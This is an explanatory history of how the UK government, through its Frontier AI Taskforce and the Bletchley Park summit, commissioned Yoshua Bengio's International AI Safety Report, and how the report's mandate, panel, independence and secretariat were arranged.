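# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the commissioning of Yoshua Bengio's "State of the Science" report

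## How the UK came to propose the report, April to November 2023

The International AI Safety Report surveys what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The UK government commissioned it in November 2023, as host of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and at first called it the "State of the Science" report. The government picked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, a Montréal AI research institute, to chair it. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems. In 2023 he was warning publicly that such systems could become catastrophically dangerous.

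The report was originally meant to cover "frontier AI", a term that officials had to define before the summit. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. At the time this meant mainly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The definition excluded powerful but narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

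The report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. The IPCC reviews published research rather than conducting its own. Its scientists set out what is known, what is not known, and how confident people should be in the findings.

### A taskforce whose job changed

Bengio became involved with the British government through a taskforce that ministers first presented largely as a way to support growth and public services. On 24 April 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is a system that learns from huge amounts of data and can then serve many purposes.) According to the announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the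 money was for infrastructure and public procurement, and ministers wanted "sovereign" British capability and wide adoption of the technology. Donelan also promised that the Taskforce would put safety first, but the reason she gave was that people and businesses would then trust AI enough to use it.

On 7 June the UK government announced that it would host the first major global summit on AI safety. On 18 June it made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018, chair of the Taskforce. According to the press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the Taskforce's main task for the coming months was now safety research in time for the summit. It would also inform work on international "guardrails" such as shared safety standards.

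The Taskforce was an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), though Hogarth liked to call it a start-up inside government and it hired at the pace of one. The department's top civil servant answered for the Taskforce's spending, its ministers answered for it in Parliament, and Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the Secretary of State. When Hogarth arrived, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience. Hogarth tracked progress by adding up the team's years of experience in frontier AI research, which reached 50 after eleven weeks and 150 by the end of October. This total measured only hiring, but hiring was the main difficulty because the government could not match what AI companies paid.

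The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) adopted its new name and introduced an advisory board in its first progress report, on 7 September. The board included Bengio, who would later chair the summit's report, and Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Three members came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, could advise on how frontline medicine was starting to use AI. The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. Ministers said in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that he was appointed to connect the Taskforce's work with the preparations for the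 summit at Bletchley.

### What the Taskforce brought to the summit

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its summit preparations in a second progress report on 30 October. It and the department's summit team had visited and held talks with more than 30 countries, at ministerial or senior level. For the first day of the summit, its researchers had prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

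Clifford described one of these demonstrations to MPs a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The researchers gave a model cues about the social class of the person asking for advice, and the advice became less ambitious when the cues suggested the person was working class. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who appeared with Clifford, told the committee that the Taskforce's early findings had driven the discussion in every roundtable. Mian also conceded that much of this work had not been peer reviewed. That was probably tolerable for a ten-minute demonstration to ministers, but it made the work a weak basis for any lasting agreement among governments about the risks. The demonstrations were also the work of only one country's officials.

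The same limit applied to the discussion paper in which the government defined frontier AI. It came out about a week before the summit and surveyed the literature on what the models could do, why they were improving so quickly, and what could go wrong, from disinformation and job losses to biological weapons and loss of control. Its eight outside reviewers included Bengio, Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for scepticism about inflated claims for AI. The government said that the reviewers had only offered comments, and that the paper represented neither their views nor official policy. The paper acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated, described itself as the start of a conversation, and concluded that more research was necessary. It was already similar in form to the report that Sunak was about to propose, but the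 US and Chinese governments had no reason to treat it as their own.

### Rival ideas for an international panel

By then, others were pressing for something more permanent. On 19 October, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* in the *Financial Times* (Suleyman, 2023). They argued that lawmakers did not understand what they were being urged to regulate. As a practical outcome for the summit, they proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, which would regularly assess the state of AI, its risks and its likely progress. Computer scientists would lead and staff it, not diplomats or political appointees. The panel would not conduct primary research or propose policies, which they believed was how the IPCC avoided conflicts of interest.

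The comparison with climate science is weakest on access to evidence. Companies do much of the leading work in AI, and outsiders cannot measure an unreleased model the way climatologists measure the atmosphere. Suleyman and Schmidt recognized this problem and hoped that a trusted panel would create an expectation of openness even before any law required it. They said that where companies held back, the panel could at least collect everything public. Such a panel would still depend on what companies chose to disclose.

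The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published a fuller version on 27 October. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) had seven signatories, among them Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They wanted a new organisation with members from around the world, a remit confined to safety and security, no regulatory powers, and funding stable enough to keep its analysis independent. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they would share detailed information, and it would help develop measures of AI progress where none existed. The signatories left open where the money would come from, how to win broad international support and how to govern the body.

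Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI unit, told The Guardian that the world should begin with an IPCC-like body, a scientific agreement that produced reports. It should then build an international research centre for AI safety like CERN, and perhaps one day an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The newspaper also reported that British officials supported an IPCC-style panel but apparently believed that it should come under the UN. The newspaper named no official, so this is weak evidence of a settled position, though it fits Clifford's statement that the summit was not about a single new institution.

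Clifford later told the committee that the government had been concerned about relying on the UN's new advisory body on AI for the next summit, partly because UN processes traditionally take a long time. The government expected AI companies to release much more powerful models in 2024 and wanted an agreed account of the science before then. A standing panel, whether under the UN or on the Carnegie plan, could hardly have recruited members, raised money and agreed rules that quickly.

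### From proposal to acceptance

Sunak responded by asking for a report and leaving the creation of an institution for later. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society on 26 October, he said that countries could not work together on the risks of AI without a shared understanding of them. The summit would try to agree a first international statement, but AI was moving so fast that any such statement would become outdated, and the shared understanding would need to be updated. He would therefore propose a "truly global expert panel", inspired by the IPCC, to report on the state of AI science. The governments and organisations at the summit would choose its members. He did not mention a treaty, a budget or a permanent office. The Carnegie proposal was published the next day, so the published version could not have influenced the speech, but Suleyman and Schmidt's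 article had already been out for a week.

In the same speech, Sunak announced that the UK would set up an AI Safety Institute. The Taskforce became that institute in November and later supplied the report's secretariat. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Governments agreed to the proposal a week later, on the second day of the summit, which was split into two sessions. Sunak chaired one for like-minded governments and AI companies on testing new models before release. Donelan chaired the other, for ministers from all the countries present, and Clifford described the report as its "core output". China was not part of the testing session. Clifford said this was because testing needed long-standing security co-operation and because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. China joined Donelan's session and signed up to the report. Backing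 a synthesis of published research committed a government to much less than opening its companies' models to foreign testers, so the US and China could both support it.

That afternoon, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced that every country had committed to nominate experts, that the UN Secretary-General supported the idea, and that Bengio had agreed to chair the "inaugural report". The UK thus had the UN's support without waiting for a UN process. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, had proposed her own IPCC-style body, and Clifford told MPs that she also welcomed the report.

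Sunak still spoke of an expert panel that would publish a report, as he had at the Royal Society. But the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the formal statement issued that day, gave the panel an advisory role and assigned the writing to Bengio and a group of academics. This was sensible with about six months until the next summit, since a panel of government nominees would have struggled to draft anything in that time. It also meant that a scientist chosen by one government would lead the writing.

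Aaron Bell, a member of the committee, asked Clifford whether a report that so many people had to agree on would be immediately out of date. Clifford replied that the UK had pushed for the next summit to come after six months instead of twelve because of this worry. Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*, asked Bengio whether lobbying might soften his report's conclusions, as governments and companies with interests in fossil fuels have reportedly tried to do with the IPCC's. Bengio was worried that it might, but thought the tight timetable would also limit the opportunity for lobbying.

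### Who commissioned it

The official accounts agree that the UK commissioned Bengio, but some are more specific about who in government did so. According to the statement of 2 November, the UK, "as host" of the summit, commissioned him to chair the report. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that DSIT commissioned him to chair the group that would write it. In May 2024, Donelan described the decision as her own, in remarks that appear in DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*: "When I commissioned Professor Bengio to produce this report last year". In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, Bengio said he had been "appointed by the UK Government".

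The other governments played a smaller part, welcoming what the Chair's Summary calls "the UK's initiative" and agreeing to support it. Only the UK government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, goes further, stating that countries "have agreed" that Bengio would lead the work. Later, the same release says they agreed to support him, which is closer to the formal statement.

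It would therefore be wrong to say that the Taskforce commissioned the report. Hogarth did not mention it in either of his progress reports. The first omission means little, because Sunak did not publicly propose the report until seven weeks later. The second is stronger evidence, because Hogarth published that update four days after Sunak's Royal Society speech and mentioned the speech only for its news about the AI Safety Institute. Taskforce staff may well have worked on the idea, since the Taskforce was part of DSIT, and Clifford had roles in both the Taskforce and the summit preparations. But the documents credit the department, its Secretary of State and the UK as summit host.

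Mian told the committee that the Taskforce's advisory board "was how we got to know Yoshua Bengio". Clifford considered it an achievement to have persuaded Bengio, and said one reason for wanting him was that he saw the urgency and felt able to commit to the deadline. The press release describes Bengio as "uniquely placed" for the job, as the most-cited computer scientist in the world, the founder of Mila, and an adviser to both the UK government and the UN.

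These are good reasons to approach Bengio, but they do not explain how the government chose him. The speeches, statements and evidence to MPs contain nothing about who first suggested him, when the government approached him, whether it considered anybody else, or whether other governments had a say before Sunak announced his name. By contrast, the IPCC's member governments elect its chair.

The gap matters because Bengio had taken sides in the debate over AI risk. He had signed open letters calling for a pause in the development of more powerful models and for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. Hemmadi (2023) pointed out in *Montreal's Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI*, published on the day of the announcement, that LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, had pushed back against such views. Some other scholars thought that warnings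 of catastrophe drew attention away from bias, discrimination and lost jobs. A fair defence of the choice is that by late 2023 the government would have had trouble finding an AI scientist of Bengio's standing who had taken no public position on these questions, though published criteria or a shortlist would have made the choice easier to defend.

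## What the governments at Bletchley asked for

As Chair of the summit, the UK government set out Bengio's task in a six-paragraph statement on 2 November 2023. The other governments did not sign it. The day before, they had signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It committed them to "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of AI safety risks and maintaining it as capabilities increased, but did not mention a report.

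In its statement, the UK government presented the report as part of that commitment and said that the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support it. The host government therefore wrote the mandate and is also the main source for the other countries' agreement to it. But every government on the statement's list later nominated an expert, which is good evidence that they did support the report.

### The mandate, clause by clause

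The report was to be "international, independent and inclusive", but the UK did not define these words. It was international in that each participating government would have a representative on the Expert Advisory Panel. This gave each government a stake in the result, but it also meant gathering comments from some thirty governments on a short timetable.

Independence was harder to reconcile with the rest of the statement, because one government, the UK, had chosen the Chair and would provide the Secretariat. The UK did agree that the scientists writing the report should have complete independence, according to the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). The interim report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it. Governments could therefore support the work without accepting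 its findings, and nobody can hold them to those findings.

In practice, "inclusive" meant the countries at the summit and some unnamed "other partner countries". Ministers told MPs in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the Declaration's signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. A group of that size was quick to assemble, but it did not include most of the world's countries, and its only African members were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

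Bengio's team was to summarise existing research, not conduct its own, which made the job feasible for a group of academics in half a year. But where nobody had published good evidence, the team could only report the gap. On biological weapons, for instance, it found only limited studies, which gave no clear evidence that current systems made pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did. Researchers had scarcely assessed future large-scale threats. Finding out more would have required new testing, which the UK assigned to its AI Safety Institute.

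Much AI research also appears without peer review. The rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) allowed the report to use such work if it was of high quality. For the interim report, the signs of quality included clear methods, a fair discussion of objections and influence in the scientific community. Influence is difficult to use as a test because the most important result in the field may be only a month old.

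The UK asked for research priorities but ruled out "policy or regulatory recommendations". Governments at Bletchley were already taking different approaches to regulating AI. The EU was preparing its AI Act, the US relied on voluntary measures and an executive order, and China had its own framework. According to the UK government's Chair's Summary, some participants suggested treating models as dangerous until developers proved them safe. A report that took sides on such proposals would probably have lost some of its sponsors. Without recommendations, ministers would have to decide for themselves how to respond to the dangers it described.

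The clause would still have allowed Bengio's team to assess how well different policies work. The IPCC does this, although its principles require it to be neutral on policy. Its chair, Jim Skea, said in a June 2026 speech (IPCC, 2026) that the panel's 2019 report on land had found that a mix of policies could deliver better results than single policies. The interim report on AI evaluates technical methods for reducing risk but does not discuss policy interventions, although the mandate did not require it to leave them out.

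The report also had to come out before the next summit, which South Korea had agreed to co-host within six months. Ministers would then have the findings when they met, but there would be little time for review. The IPCC (2013) normally requires at least 22 weeks of review: six for a first review by experts, eight for a second by experts and governments, and eight for governments to review the summary. In February 2024 the UK government eased the pressure by planning two versions, one for the second quarter and a fuller one for the fourth.

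Finally, the UK promised that the analysis would inform the UN's AI advisory body and complement work at the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental group. This made the report look less like a rival to the UN without reducing the UK's control over it. The promise did not oblige the UN body to use the analysis. The UN gained a more direct say when its technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, joined the Expert Advisory Panel.

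### How far it was "an IPCC for AI"

The government said that the report's rules drew on the IPCC's practice. The table compares the statement and those rules with the IPCC's arrangements.

| | IPCC | Report commissioned at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Two UN bodies founded it in 1988 and the UN General Assembly endorsed it | A statement by the host of a summit |
| Membership | Open to all UN member countries; 195 members | Countries at the summit and "other partner countries" |
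| Experts | Governments and others nominate authors; an elected Bureau selects them | Governments nominate advisers; the Chair appoints the authors |
| Government approval | Line by line for the summary | None |
| Length of cycle | Five to seven years | About six months for the first version |
| Permanence | A standing body | No firm plan beyond 2024 |

The most important difference between the IPCC's reports and Bengio's is government approval, which covers only part of an IPCC report. Under the IPCC procedures, governments discuss and agree every line of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that ministers are most likely to read. They give the full report only "acceptance", which means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced without having gone through it line by line. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters. Bengio's report is closer to those chapters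 than to the summary, though governments must meet to accept even the chapters.

Line-by-line approval by governments gives the IPCC's wording political weight. *Politics of Approval*, a study of the IPCC, describes how approved sentences and figures appear in ministers' speeches and shape climate negotiations. Governments have not committed themselves to the wording of Bengio's report in this way. But line-by-line approval also gives governments a chance to weaken the text. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the same process, notes that some governments have opposed references to "fossil fuel" because oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

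Government control can also be very slow. The IPCC's current cycle began in July 2023, four months before Bletchley. By March 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute, governments had failed at five sessions to agree when to publish its three main reports. India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, which also supported the AI report, were among those asking for a later date. They argued that developing countries need more time to prepare and review the drafts. The argument has force, although some observers saw obstruction, and it applies even more to a report written in six months. At Bletchley the UK had promised both inclusion and speed, and each makes the other harder to achieve.

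There are options between full approval and none. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a later UN panel's advisory council should aim for consensus but be able to amend and approve a report by a two-thirds majority. That would stop a few governments from blocking a report, but governments must first agree on the voting rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on a full set of operating principles when they created the UN panel and settled for a vague resolution.

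"An IPCC for AI" is a fair description of the type of work, but it is wrong about the report's authority and permanence. Like the IPCC, the report synthesises published research, avoids policy recommendations, draws on government-nominated experts, and records disagreement. The IPCC (2013) principles provide for explaining differing views when governments cannot reach consensus.

### From frontier AI to general-purpose AI

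The statement limited the report to "frontier AI", but the UK had already published two different definitions of the term. Its discussion paper excluded narrow systems, while the Declaration included "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm and was as capable as the most advanced models.

On 1 February 2024 the UK government renamed the "State of the Science" report the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. Its press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, called the change a re-branding, and in it Donelan still referred to "frontier AI". The rules published the same day did not define "advanced AI" and left the scope to the Chair. The new name replaced an officially defined term, "frontier AI", with an undefined one, but did not itself change which types of AI the report covered.

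Bengio's team chose general-purpose AI as the subject of the interim report. It defined this as models that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks, together with the systems built on them. A model with many uses in a single field, such as structural biology, could qualify. Within this category, the team concentrated on AI at least as capable as the leading models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, and so kept much of the earlier threshold for frontier AI.

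The report's main omission was narrow AI, including the dangerous narrow systems in the Declaration's definition. The team said it had too little time to cover narrow AI, but acknowledged that such systems can lead to biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical advice. The report also left out lethal autonomous weapons, which other forums were discussing.

The Declaration's particular concerns were cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and loss of control. The interim report also covers bias, job losses, market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. In a blog post, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) called this "a broad view on AI safety". This breadth suited a summit whose participants had disagreed about which risks to put first, and it made the report harder to dismiss as the work of a Chair known for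 warning about catastrophe. It also limited the report's depth, since a Writing Group of 16 had to cover 13 kinds of risk in a few months.

The title changed twice more. The interim report appeared as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which only rearranged the words. The January 2025 edition became the International AI Safety Report, a name the UK government had already used in the headline of its February 2024 press release. Dropping "Advanced" from the title did not extend the report to all AI, as the government still described the subject as "advanced AI models" on its page for that edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

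### Counting the countries

Published counts of the countries involved range from 28 to 30, partly because the group grew and partly because people counted the EU differently. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU backed the Declaration, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). A week later ministers told Parliament that "28 governments" had signed, which leaves out the EU. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported 29 countries "as well as the EU" in *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023), probably counting the EU twice.

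The Chair's statement of 2 November lists 29 countries and the EU. The additional country is Mexico. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, did not include Mexico two days earlier. Mexico nominated an expert to the panel, but the Declaration still did not name the country when the UK updated the Declaration's web page in February 2025.

By February 2024 the Expert Advisory Panel had 32 members, from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The 30th country was New Zealand. It was on the summit's list of confirmed attendees, but RNZ reported that it had no representative there. New Zealand had been on the panel for months when it joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024, which its science minister, Judith Collins, announced in *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*.

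Official descriptions did not always reflect changes in the panel's membership. The panel's rules refer to 31 representatives of nations "present at the Bletchley Summit", plus one from the UN. The total is right, but the 31 include the EU, which is not a nation, and New Zealand, which was not at the summit. Bengio's blog post traces the report to a "resolution" by 30 countries at Bletchley. That wording applies the panel's later membership to the summit, and "resolution" makes the Chair's statement sound more formal than it was.

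A later membership list, on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* pages, more accurately describes the 30 nations as "invited" to the summit. By July 2025, the OECD had joined these nations, the EU and the UN on the panel, and new nominees for Australia and the Philippines were pending.

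## Who decides, who advises and who runs the office

A government that nominated an expert could comment on the report but not vote on it, under the "principles and procedures" that the UK government published on 1 February 2024. The Expert Advisory Panel first met that week, according to Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Bengio and the panel agreed the rules, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, so the nominees accepted the limits on their role.

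### How the rules divide the work

| Role | Who fills it | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The UK government commissioned Bengio | Decides on scope, writers and wording |
| Writing Group | The Chair appoints its members | Drafts the report |
| Senior advisers | The Chair appoints them | Guide and support the writers |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Governments and the UN nominate its members | Comments on drafts and advises the Chair |
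| Secretariat | The UK government provides it | Recruits writers, convenes the panel and collates its comments |

Bengio also chaired the meetings of the panel that advised him. The rules include no vote and no appeal against his decisions, and no procedure for replacing the Chair or choosing a successor.

Bengio excluded company representatives from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He had no say over the governments' nominees, however, and Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group.

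The panel must meet at least twice for each report. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio wrote that panel members first helped shape its scope and later commented on the full draft. The UK government expects them to share and promote the findings in their own countries after publication, even though those countries have not endorsed the text. This gives each government somebody who knows the report and can explain it to ministers.

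Bengio filled two senior posts that the rules do not mention. Sören Mindermann of Mila became scientific lead, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, became lead writer. The rules required a breadth of views, and Bengio seems to have taken this seriously. The 26 senior advisers included both Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, and Narayanan, the Princeton sceptic.

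Bengio had the final say on the report, but it was not a statement of his opinions. The interim report's disclaimer lists him, as Chair, among the people whose views the report does not represent. He added his own comments to the January 2025 edition in a separate Chair's note. The writers had finished on 5 December 2024, before OpenAI announced striking test results for a new model, o3. In the note, Bengio wrote that AI had gained capabilities since the team assessed the risks.

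The Secretariat's work is formally administrative, but some of it can affect the report's content. Its staff advise Bengio, the Chair, on whom to appoint as writers, coordinate the edits after the panel has commented, and advise on making the text suitable for policymakers. They can't overrule him through this work, but he has only a few months and comments from 32 panel members to consider, so he has to rely on whoever sorts those comments. A poor summary could unintentionally cause him to miss a good objection.

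### An objection from Ireland

When panel members disagree about the content, the Chair and the Secretariat first seek a consensus. If the panel's meetings do not produce one, the Chair decides. The members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their dissent noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Only one of the 32 members, Ciarán Seoighe of the state research funder Science Foundation Ireland, dissented in the interim report's "Differing views" section. He found the general tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest a bleak outlook for humanity whatever anybody did, and that this could weaken its effect on policymakers.

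Seoighe also wanted future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to cover regulatory as well as technical ways of reducing the risks. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a "significant omission". In such an assessment, an organisation examines how a system could affect people's rights, such as privacy or equal treatment, before building or releasing it.

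The procedure worked as designed. Seoighe could not delay publication or make Bengio rewrite the text, but any reader can see that he disagreed and why. Readers cannot see the earlier discussion, so they cannot tell whether the writers had already softened some passages for him.

The other 31 members may also have had objections, since the contributors stated jointly that they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major". A formal dissent carries the member's name and country, and most members probably saw little reason to file one over a text that did not bind their governments. Only panel members can dissent formally. A writer or senior adviser who lost an argument had to rely on the rule that the report should explain where experts disagree and why.

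Seoighe may have had some effect on the tone. The introductory notes to the January 2025 edition include a new statement that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, in most applications. Other reviewers could have asked for it, so this is only suggestive.

The report moved away from what he wanted on human rights. For the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the focus to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left broader concerns, including human rights and fairness, mainly to other assessments such as the UN's. Bengio said this followed extensive consultation, but the 2024 rules let him decide the scope. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists a section on differing views in its contents, although the rules also allow dissents in footnotes.

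### How independent the writers were

Bengio himself is the source for the UK's agreement to give the writers complete independence, which he mentioned in his forewords to the interim report and the January 2025 edition. He had an interest in saying so, since a report that looked like a British government document would have carried less weight abroad. But the rules support his account, because they gave nobody in government the power to change the text. Seoighe's case also shows that a nominee could object publicly and still not get his way, though it is weaker evidence about the UK, which had far more contact with the writers than Ireland did.

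The writers were independent of governments, and each edition states that the writers, led by Bengio, together had full discretion over its content. But the rules gave the final decision to Bengio alone, as Chair.

The UK government went further than Bengio in 2025, when it stated that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". That claim is too strong unless "influence" means control. The same web page describes "valuable input" from industry leaders, which the Chair and writers included where needed. Bengio said the panel, which included many officials, had broadened and strengthened the interim report. The Secretariat thanked five British organisations for support, comments and feedback on that edition, including its own host, the AI Safety Institute. The January 2025 edition thanks Geoffrey Irving, whom the institute had hired as a research director a year earlier.

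British support is the most serious reason to doubt the report's independence. The UK government's January 2025 press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, calls the department's contribution "operational support" and gives no sum. The UK supplied most of the named staff, so it could have made the work much harder by withdrawing them. There is no sign that ministers used this leverage to change a finding. The ban on policy recommendations also gave them less reason to do so, since the report would rarely have to criticise a particular British government policy.

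The British state owns the text under Crown copyright, and DSIT gave both the interim report and the January 2025 edition numbers in its own research series. Ownership does not establish who chose the words, however. The government released the report under its Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they acknowledge the source. Another government or a future host could therefore reuse the work without asking the UK.

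Bengio sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, so he already had a working relationship with the government that appointed him, but this does not show that he took instructions from it. His public warnings about AI are a better reason to worry about bias than his board seat. The safeguards against his leanings as Chair are the range of people he appointed and the duty to report disagreement, and both depend heavily on him.

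About half of the panel's members in May 2024 worked for ministries, government agencies or international bodies. The US nominee, Saif Khan, came from the Department of Commerce, and the United Arab Emirates' nominee came from the Prime Minister's Office. Others, such as the members for Brazil and Chile, were university researchers. Officials could use their comments to press a government's view, but Bengio was free to reject their comments. This would be a bigger problem if the panel had to approve the text, as governments approve the IPCC's summaries.

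The UK's position on the panel was still unusual. Its first nominee was Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser. By January 2025, according to the UK government's contributor list, the nominee was Chris Johnson, the chief scientific adviser at DSIT. The same department had therefore commissioned the report, housed its Secretariat and supplied a panel member whose comments its staff would collate. Nobody has shown that Johnson's comments received special treatment, but outsiders cannot easily check.

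Publishing reviewers' comments would help. The IPCC releases them with the authors' responses, so anyone can see which objections the authors accepted. The 2024 rules do not require this, though they call for an open process, subject to "any government confidentiality and security classification issues", and for transparency about contributors' interests. The contributor lists usefully give each person's employer, but they do not record who asked for which change.

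### Who provides the Secretariat

The UK promised in November 2023 to set up a Secretariat, and Hogarth reported that the AI Safety Institute was providing it by February 2024. The institute was a convenient choice because it was already hiring people who understood the subject. It was also a slightly awkward one because the institute tests AI models and publishes research, so its staff were helping to run a review of a field in which their colleagues worked.

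The interim report lists a "UK Government Secretariat" hosted by the institute, without naming its staff, and one person from Mila, Benjamin Prud'homme. The January 2025 edition names eight people from the institute and two from Mila. The 2026 edition names nine from the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, and five from Mila. Mila's growing share made the office less British, but also tied it more closely to the Chair, because Mila was Bengio's own institute. The change did not give the other participating governments any part in running the office.

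In January 2025 the UK government announced that it would keep providing the Secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed" and that Bengio would remain Chair for 2025. It said the participating countries had agreed to this arrangement. The announcement did not set a deadline, name a candidate or explain what would make a home suitable. It mentioned two channels through which governments were already discussing AI: the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital co-operation, and the international network of AI safety institutes.

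This open-ended arrangement protects the report from a gap between hosts. It also keeps the UK in charge of the office by default, because only a move requires agreement. Bengio is now connected to one possible alternative host, as he co-chairs the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, according to the UN's *Panel Members*.

The Secretariat was still in the AI Security Institute when the second full edition came out in February 2026, according to the Office of the Chair's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Later that year the government abolished DSIT, the institute's parent department. It divided DSIT's responsibilities between two other departments and the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

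The institute continued after the department ceased to exist, and on 23 September 2026 it gained a new vice-chair, Jade Leung, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute probably still provides the Secretariat together with Mila, under the terms of January 2025. The Cabinet Office's part in the announcement suggests that the institute may now belong there, but it is not proof. The reorganisation shows that the report's office depends on one government, and a change of ministers or departments in London could disrupt work that some thirty countries support.

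### What changed for the 2026 edition

The sections of the 2024 rules on roles and disputes applied only to the first report, in its interim and full versions, and the rules were to be reviewed and updated before any further report. The UK government last changed its web page for the rules in July 2025, when it updated the list of panel members, and it has posted no new version there. The report has since moved to its own website, so any revision might not appear on the government's page. The 2026 edition keeps the basic design, giving the Chair "ultimate responsibility" and describing the panel as an advisory body.

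The 2026 writing team had more layers than the 2024 team and, with 33 writers, was about twice its size. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl, of the French research institute Inria, were lead writers. Under them were three chapter leads, four core writers and a Writing Group of 24. Mindermann and Privitera advised Bengio during planning, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants to the team. Having more writers and fewer kinds of risk to cover eased the problem of depth seen in the interim report.

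Bengio and colleagues also describe a more orderly review. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society, and the team incorporated comments "where appropriate". In this account the senior advisers review that draft, which is a smaller role than giving the writers direction, as the 2024 rules had them do. The difference may only be in how the two documents describe the role.

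The panel's role also looks narrower. According to the 2026 edition, its members "provided technical feedback only", and neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. The 2024 rules asked the panel to advise on the content without this restriction. The new wording makes it easier for officials to take part without appearing to commit their governments to anything, and harder to present the panel's involvement as political support.

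In July 2025 the United States still had a nominee, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, but none from the US. Bengio said that the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Its reasons are unclear, and may have had more to do with a general retreat from international agreements than with the text. The report did not need any government's approval, so it was still published, but without the backing of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

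## The interim report and how it was received

Bengio's team published the interim report on 17 May 2024, six months after the commission and a few days before ministers met at the AI Seoul Summit. Seventy-five experts contributed, including the Expert Advisory Panel.

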